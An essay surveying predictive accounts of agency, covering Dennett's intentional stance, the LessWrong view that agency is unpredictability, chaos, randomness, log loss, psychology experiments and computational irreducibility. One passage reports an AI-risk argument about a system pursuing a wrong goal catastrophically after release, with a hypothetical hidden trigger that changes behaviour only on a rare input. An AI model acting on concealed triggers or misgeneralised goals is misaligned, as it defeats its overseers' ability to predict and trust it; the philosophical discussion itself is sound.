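# Distinguishing agents from random and deterministic systems under predictive accounts of agency

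## Agents, random processes, rule-followers and physical systems

In philosophy and related fields, an agent is a system that acts for a purpose, rather than one that things merely happen to. People are the standard example. Animals usually count too, and some computer programs may, but stones and dice do not. Most people sort such cases easily, but the rule they use has proved hard to state. *Predictive accounts of agency* are one family of proposals for that rule. They classify a system as an agent or a non-agent by how well or badly a given kind of model predicts its behaviour. To succeed, such an account must count people as agents, but not dice, simple machines or falling stones.

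*Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (Biehl, 2018) starts from the assumption that the laws of physics are the same everywhere. A region of space with a human in it then follows the same laws as a region without one, and if those laws determine everything that happens, it is hard to see what remains for the human to make happen. Yet the two regions differ, and Biehl remarks that regions without humans or other agents are usually far less dangerous. A definition of agency therefore has to be based on some difference other than the laws of physics.

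*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) takes four conditions for agency from earlier work: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts its actions in light of that goal. The paper then argues that an observer can check these conditions only after making choices that the system does not determine. The goal condition is the most problematic, because nothing in a system's behaviour stops an observer from crediting a rock with the goal of rolling down a hill, or a broken thermostat, stuck at one output, with the goal of setting the room to 20°. Some further principle has to separate real goals from empty ones. Abel and colleagues trace one candidate to the philosopher Daniel Dennett: a goal is real enough if it is useful in explaining the system.

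Predictive accounts of agency disagree about whether an observer can predict an agent. On Dennett's *intentional stance*, a system is an agent if an observer predicts it well by assuming that it acts rationally on beliefs and desires. On the rival account, a system is an agent for any observer who does not know how it works and cannot usefully predict it at all.

### Three classes that overlap

A *deterministic system* is one whose complete present state fixes all its later states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* applies this idea to the whole world, so that given the way things are at one time, natural law fixes how they go from then on. A complete state may have to include distant things. Suppose Mary looks up tonight, notices a bright star and decides to stay outdoors longer. The state of the solar system a month ago did not fix that decision, because the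 starlight had not yet entered the solar system. A state that did fix it would have to cover a sphere one light-month in radius.

A *rule-following system* responds to each situation according to a fixed rule. A thermostat, for example, turns the heat on below the set temperature and off above it. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, call a system a *device* when it is described this way, as a direct mapping from inputs to outputs with no reference to goals.

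A *random process* is one whose individual outcomes the observer cannot predict but whose probabilities the observer knows. Rolling a fair die is the standard example.

One system can belong to several of these classes. The thermostat follows a rule and is also deterministic, because the state of its switch and of the room fixes what it does next. A rule can also involve chance, as when a robot picks left or right at random at every wall. All of these systems can be described by a *policy*, the possibly probabilistic rule that gives a system's next action from what it has observed and done. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), a policy includes what the system would do under every possible sequence of inputs, not just the one recorded, so the policy of a thermostat in a room that never cools still specifies what it would do if the room got cold.

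Anything with inputs and outputs has a policy, including a person, so it is hard to say which systems count as rule-followers. If the "situation" can include a system's entire history, then a person's policy is also a fixed rule, though an extremely long one, and every system with a policy is a rule-follower. The clear cases are systems whose response depends on very little, such as a single temperature reading.

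### Determinism and predictability

For humans and other finite observers, determinism and predictability are "not logically connected at all", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A system can have either property without the other. The two are easy to confuse when we think of the intelligence imagined by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which knew every force and position in nature at one instant and could predict the whole future from them.

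The logistic map is a standard example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008). A number x between 0 and 1 turns into a new number by the rule

x(t+1) = α · x(t) · (1 − x(t)),

and the new number then goes through the same rule. With α = 4, a start at 0.3 gives 0.84, then 0.5376, then about 0.994. Chance plays no part, and the same start always yields the same sequence. But at this value of α a small error in the starting number doubles, on average, with each step. An error of one millionth therefore grows to roughly the width of the whole range in about twenty steps, since 2 to the power of 20 is a little over a million. Someone who measures the start to six decimal places can forecast a dozen steps well, and soon after that can forecast next to nothing.

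Nobody can predict the individual tosses of a fair coin, but in about 95% of runs of 1,000 tosses, the total number of heads falls between 469 and 531. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* uses a thousand tosses to distinguish a random process from a random product. The tosses are a random process, but the outcome "at least one head" is not haphazard, because it was almost certain in advance.

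It is harder to say whether a deterministic system can itself be a random process. The same entry describes the *baker's transformation*, which acts on the points of a square. Each step stretches the square to double its width and half its height, cuts off the right half, and stacks it on top of the left half. An observer follows one point and notes only whether it lies in the left or the right half at each step. For almost every starting point, these notes look exactly like the record of a fair coin, even though the starting point determines all of them. Each note gives the next binary digit of the point's initial horizontal position, so an observer who knows only the first twenty digits can predict the first twenty notes but must guess the rest.

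The encyclopedia's entry ties random processes to objective chance. According to the entry, the baker's transformation involves no chance, and only its product looks random. Eagle (2005), in *Randomness is Unpredictability*, instead treats randomness as a special case of unpredictability, so it depends on what someone is in a position to know, and a die can be both random and deterministic. Eagle's reading suits predictive accounts of agency better because those accounts are also about observers.

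### Known odds and no odds

An observer who cannot predict the next roll of a die still knows that each face has a probability of one sixth. Under *Knightian uncertainty*, named after the economist Frank Knight, the observer cannot even assign useful probabilities. For example, someone who finds a sealed box with a lamp on top, and has no idea what is inside, cannot assign useful probabilities to when the lamp will next light.

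Opening the box might remove the ignorance by revealing ordinary odds. Norton's dome, which the entry on chance also discusses, is a stranger case from physics. A point mass rests on top of a dome of a particular shape. Newton's laws allow it to stay there forever, but they also allow it to slide off at any moment, in any direction, with nothing to set it off. The dome's symmetry makes it natural to give every direction the same probability. The laws also give no reason to favour one departure time over another, but no probability distribution can spread evenly over an infinite stretch of time and still add up to one. So the mass may slide off within the next five seconds, but the probability of this is undefined rather than zero.

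An account that equates agency with unpredictability needs this distinction from the start. Without it, every die is an agent.

### Prediction as assigning probabilities

A yes-or-no notion of prediction is too coarse for a die, which is predictable in one sense and unpredictable in another. The usual remedy is to treat a prediction as assigning a probability to each possible next outcome. Stating flatly that something will happen then means giving one outcome probability 1. An observer who knows the chances, and nothing else relevant, should adopt them as degrees of confidence. The philosopher David Lewis called this norm the Principal Principle.

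*Log loss* scores such predictions. Once the outcome is in, the forecaster pays the negative logarithm of the probability that he or she gave to it, and lower is better. Natural logarithms give the loss in nats, logarithms to base 2 give it in bits. For a fair coin the right forecast is one half each way, and the loss is

−ln(1/2) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats per toss,

or exactly 1 bit, whichever side comes up. Losses add over time, so 100 tosses cost about 69 nats. A forecaster who gives heads a probability of 0.9 pays only 0.11 nats when heads comes up but 2.30 when tails does, which on a fair coin averages 1.20. Nobody without inside information about the single tosses can beat 0.69 in the long run. That score therefore belongs to someone who has the odds exactly right and cannot call a single toss.

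Log loss does not show whether a probability was based on knowledge or was only a guess, and this matters for agency. A person facing the sealed box can assign a probability of one half to the lamp lighting in the next minute. Their loss will then be 0.69 nats a minute, just as if a fair coin toss determined whether the lamp lit.

### Six test systems

The table lists six examples, which are enough to test a criterion for agency. It sorts them by class and shows whether a successful criterion would have to count each one as an agent.

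| System | Random process? | Rule-following? | Deterministic? | Verdict to reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair die | Yes | No | Yes, if mechanics fixes each throw | Not an agent |
| Robot that turns at walls | No | Yes | Yes | Not an agent |
| Thermostat | No | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Falling stone | No | Only in a stretched sense | Yes | Not an agent |
| Chess program | No, unless it picks some moves at random | Yes, its code | Yes, with the same exception | Agent, at least within the game |
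| Person | Partly, to a stranger | Only if the rule may use a whole life history | Unknown | Agent |

The die exposes criteria that would count unpredictability as purpose. The robot drives straight until it meets a wall, then turns. Orseau and colleagues ran a similar system in a simulated grid, and *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) gives a household example, a robot vacuum that turns whenever it meets an obstacle. A good criterion must provide a reason not to say that such a machine wants to avoid walls, even though its behavior suggests it. The stone poses the same problem without any machinery. It ends up on the ground every time, so a careless definition will count reaching the ground as its goal.

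The chess program and the person are harder to exclude. The program is as deterministic as the stone and follows its code as strictly as the robot follows its turning rule, yet "it is trying to win" is a natural and useful description of it. Whether people are deterministic is an open question, but most would not expect to lose their standing as agents if physicists showed that they are. (*Compatibilism*, the view that free will can exist in a deterministic world, makes the parallel claim about freedom.) A successful criterion must therefore count some deterministic systems and some rule-followers as agents and exclude others.

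McGregor and colleagues report a long-standing split over whether simple feedback systems such as thermostats and guided torpedoes are agents or only behave, in some ways, as if they were. They leave the question of "true" agency open and ask in what sense a thermostat behaves like an agent. Recent work has mostly taken a position. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) places the thermostat below the minimum for agenthood, arguing that it compares a temperature with a setpoint but never weighs what the reading means in its situation. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that a thermostat has no inner dynamics for evaluating alternatives and "merely reacts", and concludes that behaviour alone is not enough to define agency. If that conclusion holds, it counts against any predictive account that looks only at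 behaviour. But merely reacting is weaker evidence against agency than it seems. The move-proposing network in the Go program AlphaGo, which Orseau and colleagues mention, could play at a high level by pure reaction, without searching ahead.

In their view, the thermostat is a borderline case because it can be described about equally simply as having a reaction (if the temperature is below the setting, start heating) or a goal (keep the temperature close to the setting). Abel and colleagues would add that the answer depends on what the observer counts as adapting. The thermostat adapts each time it switches if any change of output in response to input counts, but it never adapts if adapting means changing the rule.

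A successful criterion for agency does not have to settle whether a thermostat is an agent, but it must explain why people disagree about it. A criterion that counts thermostats as agents as clearly as it counts people, or excludes them as clearly as it excludes stones, does not explain why competent people argue about thermostats and not about stones.

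## Agency as behaviour that goals and beliefs predict

Dennett developed the intentional stance as a theory of belief and desire, and he called the systems that fit it *intentional systems*. He took this technical sense of "intentional" from the philosopher Franz Brentano. Beliefs and desires are intentional because they are about something, such as the milk in the fridge. A system that acts on beliefs and desires acts for a purpose, so a test for intentional systems is also a test for agency.

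### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, introduces the idea with a chess-playing computer whose human opponent wants to predict its next move. The opponent could take the *physical stance* by finding out the machine's exact physical state and using the laws of nature to trace the effects of the input through the circuits to the printed move. This would work in principle, but it involves too many variables for a person to calculate. People take the physical stance towards computers mostly when something has broken, for instance when they predict that a machine full of flood water will not play.

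From the *design stance*, the opponent ignores what the machine is made of and assumes that it works as designed. Anyone who has the program can predict the machine's move by following the instructions by hand, unless the hardware fails. In the same way, almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

By 1971 the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict in this way, so an opponent had to use the intentional stance. This means assuming that the program is well designed for winning and working out which move would be best given its goals, the rules and its information. For example, if the program has data showing that the opponent cannot see four moves ahead, its best move may be a trap that it would otherwise have no reason to set. Intentional predictions are riskier than design predictions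 because a weakness in the program can make it play a bad move even when every part works as designed.

The goals and beliefs attributed to a chess program rarely single out one move. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, estimates that perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical position have anything to be said for them. Log loss gives a rough measure of how much this narrowing improves prediction. Suppose there are 40 legal moves. A forecaster who knows the rules but not the aim of chess gives each move a probability of 1/40, for a log loss of ln 40 ≈ 3.7 nats. A forecaster who spreads almost all the probability evenly over the six sensible moves has a loss of about ln 6 ≈ 1.8 nats whenever the program plays one of them.

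One person can take the intentional stance towards a chess computer when playing against it, the design stance when rewriting its program, and the physical stance when repairing it. Dennett adds that the intentional stance works regardless of what the computer is made of, where it came from, or whether its operations are deterministic. His account can therefore count a deterministic chess program as an agent.

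### From beliefs and desires to a prediction

*True Believers* describes intentional prediction in four steps. The observer decides to treat the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and purpose, works out what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act to further those wants in light of those beliefs. Dennett's earlier paper gives the example of a mouse that can see a cat at the hole on its left and cheese at the hole on its right. The observer assumes that the mouse believes the cat and cheese are there and that it wants to eat and avoid danger. From this the observer can predict that the mouse will go right, without knowing how mice behave in mazes.

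These steps depend on what a system ought to believe and want, and Dennett gives rules for working this out. A system ought to believe all the truths that are relevant to its interests and available from its experience. A person ought to want the basic things (survival, food, comfort, freedom from pain) and whatever seems the best means of getting them. False beliefs need a special explanation, which usually starts from true ones. For example, someone might believe a falsehood because he correctly believes that Jones told him so and that Jones is clever. The observer starts by assuming that the system is perfectly rational and lowers this estimate when it falls short.

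This is circular, because an observer must know what a creature wants to infer its beliefs from its behaviour, and must know what it believes to infer its desires. Dennett accepts the circularity but names three constraints on which beliefs and desires an observer can attribute: what the creature needs to survive, the regularities in its behaviour, and the assumption that natural selection has designed it well. Without these constraints, an observer could find beliefs and desires to fit any behaviour.

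### The argument, and a lectern that stays put

Dennett's case for his definition of an intentional system can be set out as three premises.

1. Predicting people, animals and some machines from their goals and beliefs succeeds.
2. It succeeds because their behaviour contains a real pattern, which is there whether or not anyone notices it.
3. A system needs nothing beyond that pattern to have goals and beliefs.

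By Dennett's definition, any system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance really does have beliefs and desires. "Voluminously" means that the stance must yield many predictions rather than one that happens to be right. Dennett (2007) replaced "reliably" with "usefully" when he restated the definition in *Intentional Systems Theory*.

The claim that goals and beliefs predict behaviour is empirical and could have been false. Dennett compares it with astrology. If horoscopes predicted some people's behaviour, those people would be "astrological systems", but as far as anyone knows there are none. Predicting people from their goals and beliefs does work almost all the time, if the predictions are not too detailed. Nobody can forecast exactly what a stock trader will buy and sell, but an observer may be very confident that a particular trader will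 not buy utilities today.

The strategy of predicting behaviour from beliefs and desires works on too many things. An electrician once explained to Dennett that lightning always wants the best path to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one, and this was sound guidance for protecting a water pump. Dennett's hardest case is the lectern in the room where he was speaking. Suppose that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. If this successful prediction is enough to make the lectern an intentional system, then everything is an intentional system.

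Dennett excludes the lectern because the intentional stance gives observers no new predictive power. They already knew that the lectern would stay where it was, and they chose the belief and the desire to match. A physical description, on which a heavy object stays at rest until something moves it, already gives "it will stay put" a probability close to 1, so its log loss is close to zero and attributing a desire to the lectern cannot reduce it. The physical description also covers what happens when someone pushes the lectern hard, whereas the desire to stay put gives the wrong prediction unless we add that the lectern is too weak to resist. "Usefully" is therefore the better word in the definition, because predictions about the lectern are reliable but the intentional stance contributes nothing to them.

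However, whether attributing goals and beliefs to a system improves predictions seems to depend on what the observer could predict without them. Attributing goals to a thermostat may help a householder predict what it does, but not an engineer who knows the mechanism. If being an agent depends on whether such attributions help, the thermostat is an agent for the householder but not for the engineer.

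### Martians who need only physics

The philosopher Robert Nozick pressed this worry with a thought experiment about Martians so intelligent that they can predict human behaviour from microphysics alone. They can calculate the closing value of the stock market days ahead by tracking particles, without recognising brokers or buy orders. They don't need the intentional stance to predict people, just as people don't need it to predict the lectern. Humans would therefore not be agents from the Martian point of view, under the same rule that excludes the lectern.

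Dennett's 1971 paper comes close to accepting this, since it holds that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it. *True Believers* retreats from that position. Dennett now argues that observers can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that how well it would work is an objective fact. The Martians could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. But countless other movements would also have placed the order and had the same effect on the market. Martians who did not see this would be missing a real pattern.

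Dennett then imagines a prediction contest in which a human and a Martian watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. Her side of the conversation reveals that her husband is bringing his boss home within the hour, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The human's success looks like magic to the Martian, who reaches the same prediction only by calculating an enormous number of physical interactions, including the braking at an intersection that prevents a collision on the way.

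A member of Dennett's audience at Oxford objected that the Martian could also calculate the human's prediction in advance, as one more physical event, and so would not be surprised by it. Dennett grants this but thinks the Martian would still have no idea how a lump of matter with so little information about the car had produced a true sentence about it.

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is more efficient than a *bit map*, which records the data point by point. The pattern is real even if nobody ever finds that description. For example, a picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits to send as a bit map. If the picture shows five black bars with a few stray dots, a sender can use far fewer bits by describing the bars and listing the exceptions.

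Real patterns can be noisy. Suppose that each dot has probability p of being the wrong colour. Once the receiver knows the bars and the error rate, an ideal code needs on average

−p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

bits per dot. This is also the expected log loss, in bits, of a forecaster with the same knowledge. For the whole picture it comes to about 73 bits at 1% noise, 730 bits at 25%, and the full 900 bits at 50%, where the bars have vanished. The intentional stance can therefore track a real pattern even though people often do things it does not predict.

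Another of Dennett's examples puts human observers in the Martians' position. The Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, is a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns or stays on, and every other cell turns or stays off. Anyone can predict the grid perfectly by applying this rule. In principle, patterns on the grid could form a computer that plays chess. An observer who used only the rule would have to update a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps to predict a move. An observer who recognised the chess player could predict the move by looking for a good one, which would sometimes give the wrong answer but take far less work.

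I think Dennett relies on two different tests, which give different results in the Martian case. The first is whether the intentional stance improves on the predictions an observer can already make. The lectern fails this test for every observer, but humans also fail it when the observers are Martians. The second is whether a description in terms of goals and beliefs compresses the behaviour. Humans pass this test whoever is watching, so Dennett's reply to Nozick works only if compression is the right test.

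*Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay that applies Dennett's ideas to AI safety, leans towards the more relative reading. It denies that there is an observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent, and argues that a system stops looking like one once an observer fully understands its mechanism. It adds that the intentional model may still be useful for quick predictions. Under the compression test, this last point matters most, because the chess player in the Game of Life is still there after someone learns the rule for the cells.

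Compression does not make the attribution of goals fully independent of the observer. Dennett imagines two observers who attribute somewhat different beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. Both predict her behaviour well, neither does better overall, and each treats his own failed predictions as noise. They can still disagree, even about whether she will kill herself. Dennett holds that there may be no deeper fact that makes one interpretation correct, even after the event. This leaves open which goals Ella has, but she still counts as an agent because both observers must attribute goals to her to predict her behaviour at all.

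### A rock rolling down a slope

The contest over Mrs Gardner's telephone call is less convincing if we replace her husband with a rolling rock. A human sees nothing on a rugged slope that could stop the rock, and predicts that it will cross a line painted halfway down and end up at the bottom. A Martian who can only calculate forwards, one collision at a time, needs to know the exact shape of the rock and every bump in the ground. The human's success should look just as magical to the Martian, even though the human didn't use the intentional stance and the rock has no beliefs or desires.

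The Martian's surprise therefore shows only that a coarse description can predict where something will end up without tracing how it gets there. It does not show that there is a pattern of beliefs and desires for the Martian to miss. The rock's behaviour also contains a real pattern by Dennett's definition, because "it rolls to the bottom" is far shorter than a list of the rock's positions, so the rock would be an agent if a real pattern were enough for agency.

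Dennett can answer that the pattern has to be one of beliefs and desires specifically. The human's prediction about Mr Gardner depends on the meaning of a few words, while nothing about the rock depends on meaning in this way. If Mrs Gardner had asked for milk, the sounds in the kitchen would have been only slightly different, but the human would have predicted a different bottle. Dennett gives a similar example in a footnote, about a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window. The sign would draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing its meaning would affect the crowd more than changing the colour of its lettering.

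This seems to me a good answer for people, but it changes the test. Dennett's examples mostly compare the intentional stance with a calculation of every particle or cell, and almost any coarse description takes less computation than that. The fair comparison is with the best such description that leaves out goals. "Loose rocks roll downhill" is one, and adding that the rock wants to reach the bottom does not improve it. It is much harder to think of one that predicts the bottle of wine. Dennett offers no procedure for finding the best rival description or for weighing its simplicity against its accuracy. Orseau and colleagues try to fill this gap with a Bayesian calculation.

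### Past success and new conditions

The premise that a system needs nothing beyond the pattern is the most controversial of the three, because it makes the system's internal workings irrelevant to whether it has beliefs. Dennett separates two claims that he thinks people confuse. The first, which he regards as beyond serious doubt, is that the intentional stance picks out a real pattern in behaviour. The second is that the brain contains a matching pattern, with a separate internal state for each belief. He suspects that some version of the second claim is true, but thinks that people would have beliefs even if it were false.

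Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, raised a different problem in the comments on *Grokking the Intentional Stance*. A common argument for AI risk is that an AI system may do something new and catastrophic after its release because it is pursuing the wrong goal. If "pursuing a goal" means only that the goal predicts the system's behaviour well, then all the evidence for it comes from situations people have already observed, none of which involved a catastrophe. Shah asks why the goal should still predict the system's behaviour in a situation unlike any of these. He accepts the intentional stance as an explanation of the ordinary human concept of agency, but thinks arguments about AI risk need another foundation, such as knowledge of how the system works inside or what its training tends to produce.

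The objection does not depend on AI. A chess program could play strongly in every recorded game but contain an instruction to give away its queen if the opponent makes a certain rare opening move. The goal of winning would predict its play in all the recorded games, but the prediction would fail the first time an opponent made that move, and an observer could not have foreseen the failure from the record.

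In the same discussion, a respondent to Shah proposes that the intentional model must also predict behaviour in conditions unlike those used to build it. The trick chess program would then fail to qualify, at least for situations that include the rare opening. This saves the definition, but an observer can no longer establish agency from past behaviour alone, because the definition now covers the system's whole policy, in McGregor and colleagues' sense, including its responses to inputs that may never arrive. The respondent concedes that an observer needs further assumptions about what produces the behaviour to predict those responses with confidence.

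For living things, natural selection supplies some of those assumptions. Dennett imagines explorers who find unfamiliar creatures on a distant planet. If the explorers have reason to think the creatures evolved, they can expect them to respond appropriately to the more common events in their environment, and can start attributing beliefs and desires on that basis. But selection gives much less reason to expect sensible responses to events that the creatures' ancestors rarely or never met, and Shah's objection is about those cases.

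## Agency as behaviour that an observer cannot predict

Computer users sometimes feel that a misbehaving machine has a mind of its own. The programmer who wrote the software rarely feels this and looks for a bug instead. *Agency is bugs and uncertainty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, generalises from such cases to the guess that agency, in the sense of a capacity to act and make choices, is often just a sign that the observer cannot explain or predict a system's behaviour. On this account, which rivals Dennett's, a system stops being an agent for any observer who learns to predict it.

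### From game opponents to the perfect predictor

Computer-controlled characters in video games all seem less like agents as the player learns to predict them, whether they seem smart or stupid. One commenter on the post had the same experience with people. After a lot of practice at a fighting game, the commenter could beat friends with a fixed routine of getting behind them, waiting for the roll they always made, and hitting them. The best player in the state could do the same to the commenter, and said it was because the commenter played "like a robot, in a bad way."

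In another of the post's examples, someone who keeps failing to predict where a tornado will go, and so keeps ending up in danger, may feel that it is chasing them.

The limiting case is the perfect predictor in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. The predictor, which LessWrong writers call Omega, lets a person take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. Omega has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. *Agency is bugs and uncertainty* argues that people are automatons to Omega, without any agency. The post's author accepts this conclusion, which Dennett tried to avoid when Nozick raised it about the Martians, and adds in the comments that there is no absolute difference between true and apparent agency. The author also expects that people who fully understood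 their own workings would see much less agency in themselves.

The account does not count dice as agents. An observer who expects a die to behave randomly has predicted its behaviour well, whereas agency requires Knightian uncertainty.

### A hunting robot, the weather and a tornado

One commenter had programmed a simulated robot that reliably finds and eats food particles. The commenter knew exactly how the robot worked but still credited it with agency, more limited than a human's but of the same sort. If that judgement is right, a system can have agency even when an observer fully understands its mechanism. But another participant, with software development experience, reported rarely thinking of code as having a human-like capacity to act, so people's intuitions about their own programs are weak evidence.

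The robot's author has a better argument about the fighting game. The friends who always rolled were making a predictable mistake, since every roll got them hit. If they had always chosen the best defence, an expert could have predicted them just as easily, but probably would not have called them robots, because they would have understood the game. They looked mechanical because they failed to adjust. A longer comment adds that the post moves between agency, intelligence and personhood. A player with predictable moves may seem dumb, but is still making choices.

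The weather raises the opposite problem, because it is hard to predict but does not seem to have purposes. One reply was that forecasters have fairly accurate probabilistic models of the weather, so it counts as random, like dice, whereas people have no comparable model of a conversation. Another commenter pointed out that ancient people, who had no such models, did see a god behind the weather. These replies keep the account consistent, but they imply that agency depends on what observers know, so the weather stopped being an agent when people learned to forecast it, although nothing about the atmosphere had changed.

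The longer comment also objects that "agent or random" is a very limited set of hypotheses. When people cannot predict something, such as a swaying weather vane or the next card from a deck, they look for explanations. A planning mind is one candidate, but it stays credible only if someone really is controlling what happens. The sealed box with a lamp on top, for example, might contain a person with a switch, a faulty timer or a lump of radioactive material, and not knowing which is no evidence that it contains a person.

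The account misses that something can look like an agent because a hypothesis about its goal predicts its behaviour well, and the tornado example shows this most clearly. A commenter objected that a tornado would not follow someone by chance, so one that kept following a person who tried to get away would be evidence of purpose. Suppose that the tornado can turn in any of eight directions and turns towards the fleeing person five times in a row. If all directions were equally likely each time, the probability of this would be 1 in 8⁵, or 1 in 32,768. A forecaster who gives each direction a probability of 1/8 has a log loss of ln 8 ≈ 2.08 nats per turn, while one who gives "towards the person" a probability of 0.9 has a log loss of only 0.11.

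The post's author answered that the person's movements might disturb the air and draw the tornado along, in which case the tornado would have no purpose. This is a fair objection to the goal hypothesis, but it does not support the unpredictability account, because the tornado is equally predictable either way. The critic replied that iron filings follow a magnet and a dog follows its master, and proposed that a follower has a purpose only if it spends energy on the pursuit.

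### Experiments on seeing a mind

Psychologists have tested whether unpredictable behaviour makes people see a mind or a free choice. In *Mistaking Randomness for Free Will*, Ebert and Wegner (2011) found that people felt freer when the experimenters prompted them to act in a random sequence. Ebert and Wegner conclude that people attribute randomness in behaviour to free will, and suggest that this is one reason belief in free will is so widespread.

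In *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) studied when people attribute human-like minds to machines. They first surveyed two groups of students about their own computers. In the first group, of 49 students, those whose computers malfunctioned more often were more likely to say that the computer appeared to have a mind of its own (a correlation of 0.52). In the second, of 63, students whose computers malfunctioned more often were also more likely to say that the computer appeared to have beliefs and desires (a correlation of 0.34). These surveys cannot show that malfunctions cause people to see minds in computers, because students who know little about computers might both have more trouble with them and describe them differently.

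The next study was an experiment in which 32 people were given descriptions of 30 robotic gadgets. The descriptions made half of the gadgets sound predictable and the other half unpredictable, and the experimenters swapped them for half of the participants so that every gadget appeared in both versions. For example, the predictable version of an alarm clock called Clocky could be programmed either to run away or to jump on top of its owner when the owner pressed snooze. The unpredictable version did one or the other. Participants rated how far each gadget had a mind of its own, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 7. The average rating was 2.02 for the unpredictable gadgets and 1.69 for the predictable ones.

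The difference was statistically reliable, but disobedience might explain it as well as unpredictability does. The predictable Clocky also obeys its owner, and participants rated their control over the predictable gadgets at 5.11, compared with 2.85 for the others.

A later study by Waytz and colleagues avoids most of this problem. Fifty-five visitors to a Chicago museum each put ten yes-or-no questions to what they believed was the operating system of a robot called Asimo. The answers came in random order, regardless of the questions, with five yeses and five noes in one condition, eight yeses in another and eight noes in a third. A forecaster who gave each answer a probability equal to its share of the ten would have an average log loss of 0.69 nats per answer in the even condition and 0.50 in the other two.

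| Asimo's answers | Rated predictability (1–5) | Rated human-like mind (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Five yes, five no | 2.42 | 1.87 |
| Eight yes, two no | 2.88 | 1.57 |
| Two yes, eight no | 3.79 | 1.26 |

Participants rated the robot with evenly split answers significantly higher for mind than the other two combined, although the difference between it and the mostly-yes robot alone was not significant. They did not report understanding it any less. This is weak evidence against a suggestion in the LessWrong discussion that people see agency in things they feel they do not understand, rather than in things they cannot predict.

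Waytz and colleagues scanned the brains of 23 volunteers to look for evidence that such ratings are more than a figure of speech. Part of the medial prefrontal cortex was more active when the volunteers judged unpredictable gadgets than when they judged predictable ones. This region is also active when people think about other people's minds, but it has other functions, including processing prediction errors, so its activity alone does not show that the volunteers were attributing minds to the gadgets.

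These experiments make it plausible that unpredictability leads people to see more agency in a machine, but they fit the LessWrong account less well than they first seem to. Asimo's answers were effectively random, and the account is supposed to exclude random systems. The visitors did not know this, so a defender could say that they were under Knightian uncertainty. The ratings were also very low. They averaged 1.87 on a scale that starts at 1, so most visitors saw hardly any mind in the robot.

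Waytz and colleagues' own explanation is closer to Dennett's view. They argue that people think of a thing as human-like in order to make sense of it. They found that people did this more when they had an incentive to predict the thing accurately, and that it made the thing seem more predictable and understandable. If so, unpredictability would prompt people to try the intentional stance in the hope of better predictions. In the comments on the LessWrong post, its author similarly says that failing to predict a thing forces people to take the stance.

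Something that makes people see agency need not be part of what agency is. Hot roads make people see water, for example, but explaining that illusion does not explain what water is. Ebert and Wegner's title assumes that the people in their experiments were mistaken. To treat these results as evidence about agency itself, one must already accept that apparent agency is the only kind.

### Processes with no shortcut

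On the LessWrong account, a system stops being an agent for an observer who has learned enough to predict it. To avoid this, the account would need a kind of unpredictability that remains even when the observer knows the mechanism. The usual candidate is Stephen Wolfram's idea of *computational irreducibility*. A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find out what it will do faster than by running it or simulating it in full detail. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, contrast this with the orbit of a gas planet, which an astronomer can calculate from Kepler's laws without tracking the planet's gas molecules.

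Two rows of cells, each cell either on or off, show how deterministic systems can differ in predictability. In the first row, every cell copies its left neighbour at each step. To find the state of a cell after a million steps, an observer need only check the starting state of the cell a million places to its left. The second row follows Rule 110: an "on" cell turns off exactly when both of its neighbours are on, and an "off" cell turns on exactly when its right neighbour is on. This rule is hardly more complicated, but Matthew Cook proved that it can carry out any computation, given a suitable starting row. Nobody knows a general way to find a later state without working through the steps in between, and most people who study such systems doubt that there is one.

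Wolfram suspects that human brains are irreducible in this sense, and that this is why the human will appears free. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord objected that a will may appear free without being free. A simpler objection is that irreducibility cannot be what separates agents from other systems, because it is also common among very simple automata. Rule 110, for example, is as irreducible as anything Wolfram describes, but a row of cells following that rule has no more purpose than a die.

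The physicist Seth Lloyd reached a related result about how long prediction takes. Suppose a program could predict every decision-maker that takes at most a time T to answer yes or no, and always finished well before T. Someone could then build a decision-maker that runs the program on itself and gives the opposite answer within T, and the program would be wrong about it. A predictor that works for every possible decision-maker must therefore sometimes take longer than the decision itself. This limit does not apply to a predictor built for one thermostat, or even one person, which could still be right every time and well in advance.

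### The cook and the computer in the safe

Krumm and Müller argue that whether a choice is free does not depend on how quickly a computer can simulate it. In their thought experiment, a cook called John knows thousands of breakfasts and chooses among them according to his mood and memories. One night, in a world where physics is deterministic and computable, scientists scan John and his flat perfectly. They lock the data in a safe with a powerful computer that simulates everything up to breakfast. The next morning John remembers his late wife, who was Canadian, and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. The computer's result matches what he does. It may have finished half an hour before breakfast or several days after it, but John's choice was surely just as free in either case.

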